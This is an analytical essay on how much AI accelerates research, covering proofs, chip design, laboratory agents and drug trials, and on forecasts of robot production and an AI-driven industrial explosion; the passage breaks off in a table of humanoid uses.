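On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, which he wrote "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians already know the proof is correct, but they will need much longer to learn from it. When hobbyists rebuild a video game's source code, a computer can check their work just as quickly by comparing the rebuilt program with the original. Rebuilding a game used to take volunteer teams years. In October, 404 Media reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing because AI had broken the community side of the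 work.

### Designs that a simulator can check

Engineers at Duke University built a group of agents to design metamaterials, which get their unusual properties from their structure rather than their chemistry. The agents must find a structure that responds to electromagnetic waves in a particular way. One agent organises the data, another writes a neural network that learns from simulated examples, and a third checks the work. A fourth then uses the network to work backward from that response to a structure.

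Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *“Virtual Scientists” Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025) reports that over thousands of trials, AI agents did worse on average than the laboratory's previous PhD students, but the agents' best designs were comparable to the students'. An engineer who needs only one good design can ignore the rest if checking them takes almost no time or money.

The agents applied a method the laboratory had invented to problems it had already solved. The university says the agents took a fraction of an expert's time but gives no figures. This saving also doesn't include the work of building the system. Dary Lu, the student who led the project, said the hardest part was probably programming the agents to judge when they needed more data.

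Chip designers also rely on simulation, but a factory then has to make the chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each change, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit used in Google's AI chips. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them and added the change to a chip then in development.

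AlphaEvolve's software improvements came into use much sooner. By the time Google announced the system, one of its scheduling rules had been recovering about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. AlphaEvolve also made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

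*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes improvements to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, to processor cores based on the open RISC-V standard, and to AMD's graphics chips, where the gains were up to 14%. The improved Jalapeño circuits are in working chips. Fabrication alone takes about six months, so a change that a model proposed to AMD this autumn could not be in a finished chip before next spring.

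#### How long Jalapeño took

Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom, runs trained AI models rather than training new ones. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped engineers explore ways to implement the design, sped up the cycle of measurement and checking, and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures reported by Shan, Xie and Nanos in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), AI made the matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic in a language model, 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic units 8% smaller.

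OpenAI says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Tape-out is when a company sends the finished design to the factory, so most of the physical work comes afterwards.

| Milestone | Date | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the team | Mid-2024 | −16 |
| Initial design | About February 2025 | −9 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 0 |
| Engineers start testing real chips | About May 2026 | 6 |
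| First use in data centres (planned) | End of 2026 | 13 |
| Most of the first production (planned) | End of 2027 | 25 |

When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it said the nine months ran "from design to production". That is misleading, because large-scale production only begins in 2027.

Nobody knows how long the design would have taken without AI. If it had taken 18 months, the time from initial design to first use would have been 31 months instead of 22, so AI would have made the whole process 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI had produced the design instantly, the remaining steps would still have taken 13 months.

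The nine months may also exclude earlier work. In February 2025, about when the nine months began, TechNode (2025) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI expected to tape out its first chip by the middle of that year and mass-produce it by 2026. The report described a chip for training, so the plans may have changed. But if it was the same project, much of the design already existed by then, and the chip was months late.

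Shan and colleagues consider the schedule extremely fast and take it as evidence that AI is accelerating chip design. They also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer with less success, but they differ from OpenAI in all of these ways, so they are a poor comparison for measuring AI's contribution.

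OpenAI measured Jalapeño doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison. They found Jalapeño ahead of Rubin on power and about level on cost, though OpenAI supplied the numbers and the analysts watched only some of the tests. Circuits that are 8% or 10% smaller can't account for an advantage this large. Most of it probably comes from the chip's overall design, which keeps data close to the cores that use it.

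#### Faster software on the same chip

Comparing Jalapeño's hardware with its software provides the best evidence on checking time. In less than two weeks, OpenAI more than doubled the chip's throughput at some settings by improving the code that runs on it. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so engineers can test code before running it on a real chip.

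Meanwhile, a revised version of the hardware was expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt, and in August it was still in the factory. The same company was using AI to improve both its code and its hardware, but a bad circuit can delay work by months, whereas an agent can discard bad code immediately.

A tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars, according to TechNode, and if the chip doesn't work, engineers have to find the fault and start the process again. Shilov writes in *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* that a complex chip may enter production in 9 to 12 months if the first silicon works. A chip company therefore has to choose between designs in simulation rather than build a hundred and keep the best, and it can miss faults that the simulation doesn't model.

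This also limits how quickly AI can improve the chips it runs on. At Jalapeño's pace, it takes almost two years to go from starting a design to using the first chips. OpenAI can get new chips more often than that by overlapping generations (a second is well under way and work on a third has begun), but engineers then have to start each design before they know how the previous one performs in daily use.

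### Ideas that need a laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that read the literature on a question, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, made a similar system called Robin, which also analyses experimental data. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026. People did the laboratory work in both cases.

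Co-Scientist's best-known result, from early 2025, concerns pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria. After about ten years on the problem, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, that these pieces can pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter different bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question, and after two days it ranked this explanation first.

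The team's ten years included the experiments that showed the explanation was right, and Co-Scientist did none of those. The ratio of ten years to two days, about 1,800, is therefore not a like-for-like speed-up. Co-Scientist also had access to the team's 2023 paper on how the DNA takes virus tails. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything was already published, "but in different bits". Combining those bits was still valuable because an early hint could have saved the team years of following wrong leads. Weitzman thought this kind of search through combinations of existing ideas would limit growth.

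At Stanford, Gary Peltz, who studies liver disease, tested three treatments for liver scarring that Co-Scientist had suggested and two that he had chosen himself. In liver tissue grown in the laboratory, two of the three AI suggestions reduced scarring and neither of his did. Five treatments are far too few to show whether the AI's suggestions are generally better than his. Another researcher, Steven O'Reilly, told *New Scientist* that the drugs the AI suggested were already well known to act against scarring.

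Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cultured cells. Robin analysed the results, suggested an experiment to find out how the best drug worked, and then drew up a second list of drugs. The strongest candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse went from the idea for the project to a submitted paper in about two and a half months.

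That is quick for a biology project, and Robin did much of the reading, planning and analysis. But nobody timed a similar team working without Robin, and tests on cultured cells are fast. Doctors already know a lot about ripasudil's safety, so researchers might be able to skip some early trials. They would still have to show that the drug protects patients' sight from a disease that usually develops over years.

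#### Laboratories that AI can operate

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went further by letting GPT-5 run experiments. They wanted to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, which is done by mixing the protein-making machinery from cells with chemicals. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, a program checked that the laboratory could physically make them, and Ginkgo's robots combined the liquids and measured the protein. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

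The cost of a gram of protein fell 40%, from the previous best of $698 to $422. GPT-5 passed the previous best after three rounds and about two months, once it had access to the web and relevant papers. People still prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and improved the experimental procedure.

This is an advance, but it is unclear how much of it came from GPT-5. Anyone with enough robots to test 36,000 mixtures might find a cheaper one, and a standard optimisation program could also have chosen which mixtures to test. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported the result for only one protein, a fluorescent one whose glow makes it unusually easy to measure. Each round would take far longer with a protein that researchers could only assess by testing it in animals.

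An automated laboratory can also produce wrong answers quickly. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and UC Berkeley described the A-Lab in *Nature*. Software chose recipes for inorganic materials predicted by earlier calculations. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The researchers reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials, which they described as novel.

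Other chemists soon disputed this. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined each product and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought it had probably made a known compound in about two thirds of the cases. In the predicted crystal structures, different metals occupy fixed positions, but in many real materials the metals are mixed randomly across those positions. An ordered version therefore looks new on a computer even when the real material is already in the literature.

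Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended its main claim that a laboratory could make predicted materials without people. He accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better. The robots did work around the clock, so the A-Lab is reasonable evidence for faster mixing and heating but poor evidence for faster discovery. As with the robot agents whose faulty success checker misled every later session, more experiments could not correct the error because the same program evaluated all of them.

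### Drugs that need patients

Results take longest to check in medicine. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is among the most advanced drugs for which AI helped to choose both the target (a protein involved in the disease) and the molecule. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico says it chose the molecule about 18 months after the project started and reached the first trial in people after about 30 months. Drug developers often need about five years to reach that stage.

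The trials then took longer than all the earlier work. They began around the start of 2022, and in November 2024 Insilico announced the first evidence that the drug might help patients. *Nature Medicine* published the full results of that trial in June 2025. In it, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. Nintedanib, an existing drug for the same disease, won approval after trials that followed about a thousand patients for a year.

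Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has advanced further. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it largely with physics simulations, supported by machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Takeda, which bought it, reported success in two large final-stage trials in December 2025 and planned to apply for approval. Those trials took about two years, and earlier ones took several more.

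Faster design alone can't speed up drug development much. Suppose a drug normally takes five years to reach its first trial and eight more to reach approval. If AI halves the time to the first trial, the total falls from 13 years to 10.5, a 1.24-fold speed-up. With instant design, the total would fall to 8 years, a 1.6-fold speed-up.

Success rates could matter more than speed, since around nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about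 the same rate as for other drugs.

Those numbers are small, but the split makes sense. Chemists can test a molecule for many kinds of toxicity before the first trial, so AI has plenty of data to learn from. But often only testing in patients can show whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease.

Faster research hasn't prevented drugs from failing. DSP-1181, which the company Exscientia designed with AI, entered its first trial in 2020 after less than a year of research, instead of the typical four or five. Its developer, Sumitomo, dropped it after that trial. In 2025 Recursion, another AI drug company, stopped work on REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. It did so because early signs of a benefit didn't last in longer follow-up, which means a shorter trial would have made the drug look better than it was.

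Amodei expects AI to shorten trials too. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that researchers could show sooner that a very effective drug works. The formula for trial size supports him, since a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. But more effective drugs don't make a slow disease progress faster, and doctors can't observe ten years of side effects in one year. AI could help if it found early signs, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predict how patients will do years later. Researchers would first have to follow patients for years to find out which signs are reliable.

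### Selected successes

These case reports can show that AI is able to do something, but not how often it does it, because they all became known when something interesting happened. A laboratory that spends three months on AI-suggested drugs and finds nothing usually has no reason to announce it. If a thousand laboratories try an AI system in a year and it helps one in fifty of them, the public could read twenty success stories about a system that wasted the other 980 laboratories' time.

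Nearly all of these cases also lack a proper comparison, because the time without AI is a guess, an industry average, or the time an earlier team needed when less was known. The most convincing measurement of AI in a working laboratory seemed to provide one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in 2024 by a doctoral student at MIT, reported on 1,018 scientists at a large company that had given them an AI tool for designing materials. Teams supposedly received the tool in random order, so those still waiting provided the comparison. The paper reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, which led to 17% more product prototypes.

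The paper attracted much attention and praise from leading economists. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Neither the results nor any forecast that depends on them should count as evidence. The reported gains shrank from materials to patents to products, which was very plausible and is perhaps one reason so many people believed the results.

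Without that study, the evidence that checking time explains the differences between fields depends on comparing very different projects. The results so far fit that explanation, since AI has produced finished mathematics and software, parts of working chips, promising results in cells, and drugs that are still in trials. Scientists surveyed about AI also report that testing is becoming the bottleneck. But fields with quick checks also differ in other ways that help AI. Mathematicians and programmers write down most of what they know, so language models can learn it from text, and AI companies train their models heavily on problems that a computer can grade. Agents may therefore be better at mathematics than at biology even before anyone checks their work, and faster laboratories alone wouldn't close that gap.

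Jalapeño avoids some of these problems because the code and the circuits belong to the same machine. A robot also combines code and hardware. An engineer can test a new grasping program on a real arm in a minute, so agents can try hundreds of versions in a day. Testing whether a new gearbox will last five years takes months, even if the engineer speeds up the wear by running it continuously under a heavier load. The test takes just as long when an agent designed the gearbox, and it cannot start until someone has made one.

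## Production and adoption data: how quickly robots could be built and used

Even if robot software becomes very good, manufacturers still have to build the robots and customers have to find uses for them. Production and sales figures show how quickly manufacturers are building robots and customers are adopting them now. To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became far more capable, researchers have studied wartime factories, supply chains and economy-wide accounts.

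### Robot production today

The most detailed production estimates come from Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), which estimates how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robots with four legs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
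| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms have worked in car and electronics factories for decades, and their production is growing most slowly. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably an anomaly. It started from a few hundred robots, and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

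Forecasts of humanoid production are very sensitive to the doubling time. The table starts from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and assumes steady growth.

| Doubling time | Doublings by 2031 | Humanoids made in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 65 million |
| 7 months | 10.3 | 20 million |
| 9 months | 8 | 4 million |
| 12 months | 6 | 1 million |

Lengthening the doubling time from six months to seven removes more than two thirds of the projected robots. Nobody can measure the doubling time that accurately, because analysts don't agree on how many humanoids were shipped. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts it above 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump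 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The counts may use different definitions. For instance, some may include robots with two arms on a wheeled base while others leave them out.

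Growth rates are more reliable when the same firm counts both years. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same total for 2025 as Epoch. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to the Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025, which is a doubling roughly every seven months.

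IDC expects growth to slow. It forecasts more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean output doubling about once a year until then.

### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that manufacturers could sell as many as they made. For comparison, they looked at how fast factories expanded in wartime. US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. The yearly growth factor for Soviet tank output rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar change would shorten the doubling time for quadruped robots from ten months to between five and eight.

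Wartime production could understate or overstate how quickly robots could be built. A robot that can replace a manual worker would attract far more private money than a tank. But governments at war can order car makers to switch products, and even with that power the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot maker with unlimited money could build a factory in China in six to nine months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although refitting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.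 This is a large project, but the world's car industry has more than enough resources for it.

Precision reducers are a tighter limit. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid needs one at every major joint. The low-to-medium-cost humanoid in Epoch's calculation uses six planetary reducers, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry got any, and the supply of another type of reducer sets the same limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that making a hundred times as many robots would hardly affect their supply.

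If humanoid output keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 500,000 a year in 2028. The limit set by the supply of reducers should have risen by then, because making them doesn't require the extreme cleanliness of a chip factory and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. More dexterous humanoids are the best suited to varied manual work, but they are also the hardest to make in large numbers because they need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

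Assuming a surge at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The wartime comparison alone had suggested 10 to 30 million, but their lower estimates allow for manufacturers spending much of 2028 building factories.

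Even 10 million robots a year is slow, because billions of people do physical work and building a billion robots at that rate would take a century. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run the whole expansion, and they leave out the possibility that robots help build more robots.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from that possibility and divides the process into three stages.

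In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives them advice, improves the production process and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and triple each firm's by bringing both closer to today's best. Another doubling could come from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together these would increase output about tenfold. The tripling is probably optimistic, because the best firms often have better machines and products as well as better managers, and advice can't supply the machines or products.

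In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can produce another network of factories like their own, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many of the first robots may be humanoids because existing equipment is designed for people, but specialised machines would probably replace the humanoids.

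The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far smaller than today's do the building. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines. These animals are evidence that the laws of physics allow machines to double this quickly, but they don't indicate when anyone could design one.

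#### How fast the first doubling would be

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year, assuming today's machines and abundant AI to control them. They reach this estimate in two ways.

One way to estimate how quickly robot production could grow is to compare manufacturing output with the capital used to produce it. Each year, US manufacturing adds value worth about half of its physical capital (its buildings and machines). If all of that value went into new capital, the amount of capital would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

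The other approach is to work out how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and as well as the best people would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

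Most of these adjustments are guesses. The note describes itself as rough. Its main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but one appendix ends with "a few years".

#### How learning by doing shortens it

Manufacturers tend to get better at making something as they make more of it. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Across the US economy, production has to double about three times before the cost halves. For individual industries, the number of doublings is mostly between one and ten, though computer chips are an extreme exception at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five.

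Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace then increases in steps.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until there are 512 times as many robots |
|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5 years and 3 months |
| 1 | 2 years |

Learning therefore matters as much as the initial doubling time. This year's figures suggest slow learning so far. Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, while half-yearly shipments rose more than fivefold. At that rate, production would have to double seven or eight times to halve the price. This is weak evidence, since the average also depends on whether customers buy small robots or large ones. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the factories, machine tools and power plants behind the robots may get cheaper more slowly than the robots themselves.

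### An estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, tried to include all of those other machines in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US government's most recent detailed tables cover 2017 and about 400 industries. Binder added companion data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He then calculated how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work and nobody invented anything new.

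#### An example with two industries

Suppose an economy consists of a machine factory and a power plant, where robots do all the work and count as machines. It starts the year with 100 machines, 50 in each place. Each machine in the factory makes 2.2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes one unit of electricity to make. Each machine in the power plant supplies 2.2 units a year. The factory therefore uses all 110 units of electricity to make 110 machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the total doubles to 200 by the end of the year.

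If a cleaner power plant needs twice as many machines to produce the same electricity, the best arrangement puts a third of the machines in the factory and two thirds in the power plant. A hundred machines then make only about 73 new ones a year, and the economy takes 1.4 years to double. If the economy keeps the original power plant but people take half of everything the factory makes, growth falls to 45% a year and doubling takes 1.9 years.

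Growth also depends on the starting mix of machines. With 10 machines in the factory and 90 in the power plant, the economy makes only 22 new machines in the first year, which is 12% growth after wear. If all the new machines go into the factory, growth rises to 51% in the second year.

With 400 industries the calculation is the same in principle, but it takes matrices:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

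*x* lists the output of every industry. *A* contains the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment it has to own. The calculation finds the growth rate *g* at which a fixed mix of industries uses all its output to keep running and to expand.

#### Why the answer is about a year

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts by assuming that labour is free, then adds one cost at a time. Its figures assume that factories run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

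| Included in the estimate | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The economy grows much more slowly today because there is little reason to build factories that nobody can staff. People consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also produce their own workers, owners could use most of the output to expand. Similar calculations for 15 other rich countries give doubling times between about 1 and 1.8 years, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

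In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Changing over would take time. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy production to track the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3.

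Binder estimates how much an economy can produce rather than how fast technology will progress. Production still affects the pace of technology because research needs laboratories, test equipment and power. In the pessimistic version of the century-in-a-decade calculation, where thinking can't easily replace physical tests, testing capacity has to reach about 350 times its original level within ten years. Doubling every 14 months would be enough. But on the path that starts from today's economy, energy production would grow only a little more than tenfold in ten years. Test equipment is a small part of the economy and could grow faster than that, though it would still need power.

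### Objections to rapid doubling

Both estimates assume robots that can do essentially all physical work, and neither is evidence that such robots are coming. Binder argues that they would come soon after AI that can do any job on a computer. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. These machines lacked a cheap and competent controller. He adds that people farm and weld with hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

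This is a good answer to the claim that robots need human-like hands, but it is less convincing about speed. Binder acknowledges that remote-controlled machines were worth using only where a person couldn't go. Current robots are slow even at jobs they do reliably. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. The arm in the Graph-as-Policy experiments took almost ten times as long per item as the industrial standard. A robot that slow would take more than a year to pay for itself.

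Robots might learn to do all but a few tasks. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone else can move into that task. Jones and Tonetti's model gives only a 3.6-fold gain when 5% of tasks need people, because that figure assumes no extra people move into the remaining tasks. In reality some would, but an accountant would need years of training to replace a specialist in aligning machine tools.

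Replacing workers takes robots and computer chips, and Binder may have underestimated their cost. But even if both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at today's factory hours rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1, because robots and data centres are a small part of an economy made up mostly of factories, metals and machinery.

**Energy.** The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck. Cheap oil would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. The doubling time rises from about 11 months to 1.4 years with nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030, and to 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A commenter on the piece objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder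 agreed. Energy therefore seems likely to slow an industrial explosion considerably, but these figures don't suggest it would stop one.

**Minerals.** Copper is a harder case than most metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the number of buildings and machines would take about as much new copper as people have ever mined. Miners would have to use poorer ore. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, and mining would take roughly three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Yet mining is such a small part of the economy that even a 20-fold increase in equipment per tonne for copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers Binder's growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

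In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that raw materials have never held back growth before, so sceptics should explain why this time would be different. One possible reason is that mines take years to open, and miners kept up with past growth because it was slow.

An industry can become a bottleneck even if its share of output is small. Reducers make up a negligible share of the US economy, but at present they limit the world to about half a million humanoids a year. Binder's input-output tables group reducers with other machinery, and his method assumes that whole industry can expand at the same rate. Commenters raised the same concern about advanced computer chips. Binder answered that chips are a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long delivery times by expanding sooner, but he accepted that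 his tables could hide a bottleneck within a larger industry. This looks like the main technical weakness of his method. It affects the first few doublings most, before there has been time to build more reducer and chip factories.

**Permits.** The input-output model includes delays but not refused permits. A factory that takes two years to build ties up its materials for about a year on average, which alone would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 14. A country that refuses permission for power lines, mines or the robots themselves could stop growth within its borders. Binder replies that the factories would then go to another country, which would become so much richer and better armed that others would have to follow. That may be true of factories, but it is less clear for mines and power plants, which depend on local geology and consent. Competing countries could also reach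 an agreement.

Another commenter doubted that there would be enough demand, asking who would buy a car every other day. According to Binder, raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on new kinds of goods or on governments competing for military power.

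Some of Binder's assumptions are also cautious. He holds technology fixed, and his production methods come from factories designed for people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adapts those methods to robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months. The two estimates are good evidence that yearly doubling is physically possible once robots can do nearly all physical work, but much weaker evidence about the years before that, when robots can do only some of it.

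### Why useful technologies spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that that period could last decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them well. AI can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the last step much, because that step depends on how fast people change their habits, companies reorganise and regulators become satisfied that a product is safe.

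Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and managers and workers who knew how to use it.

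The economist Paul David described in 1990 how slowly US factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. The motors worked well for most of that time, so better motors would not have helped much.

AI would remove some of the delay. An agent could design a new factory layout and test it in simulation in an afternoon. But the owner would still have to pay to replace a working building, retrain the staff, and discover in daily use the problems that didn't appear in the simulation.

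Binder replies that AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also expects adopting AI workers to be more like hiring skilled employees than installing a new kind of machine, because they could adapt to a workplace instead of requiring it to adapt to them. He considers a few years of slow adoption minor, since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

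Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the comparison with computers. Personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, and surveys may count someone who does so once a week as a user. They cited an estimate that generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of US working hours in 2024. People now use AI far more than that, but trying a technology is still different from depending on it.

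Adopting robots is more like adopting electric motors than chatbots, because a customer has to buy them, install them and make the area around them safe. Humanoids are an attempt to avoid refitting the workplace, since they can, in principle, use the same doors, shelves and tools as people. If that works, companies could adopt them quickly but might gain relatively little at first, like the factory owners who installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts. The most productive robot factories would probably have no workstations designed for people.

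### What humanoids do in paid work

Most humanoids don't yet do the work that these forecasts are about. Counterpoint Research divides shipments in the first half of 2026 by use:

| Use | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performances, research and producing training data | Over 60% |
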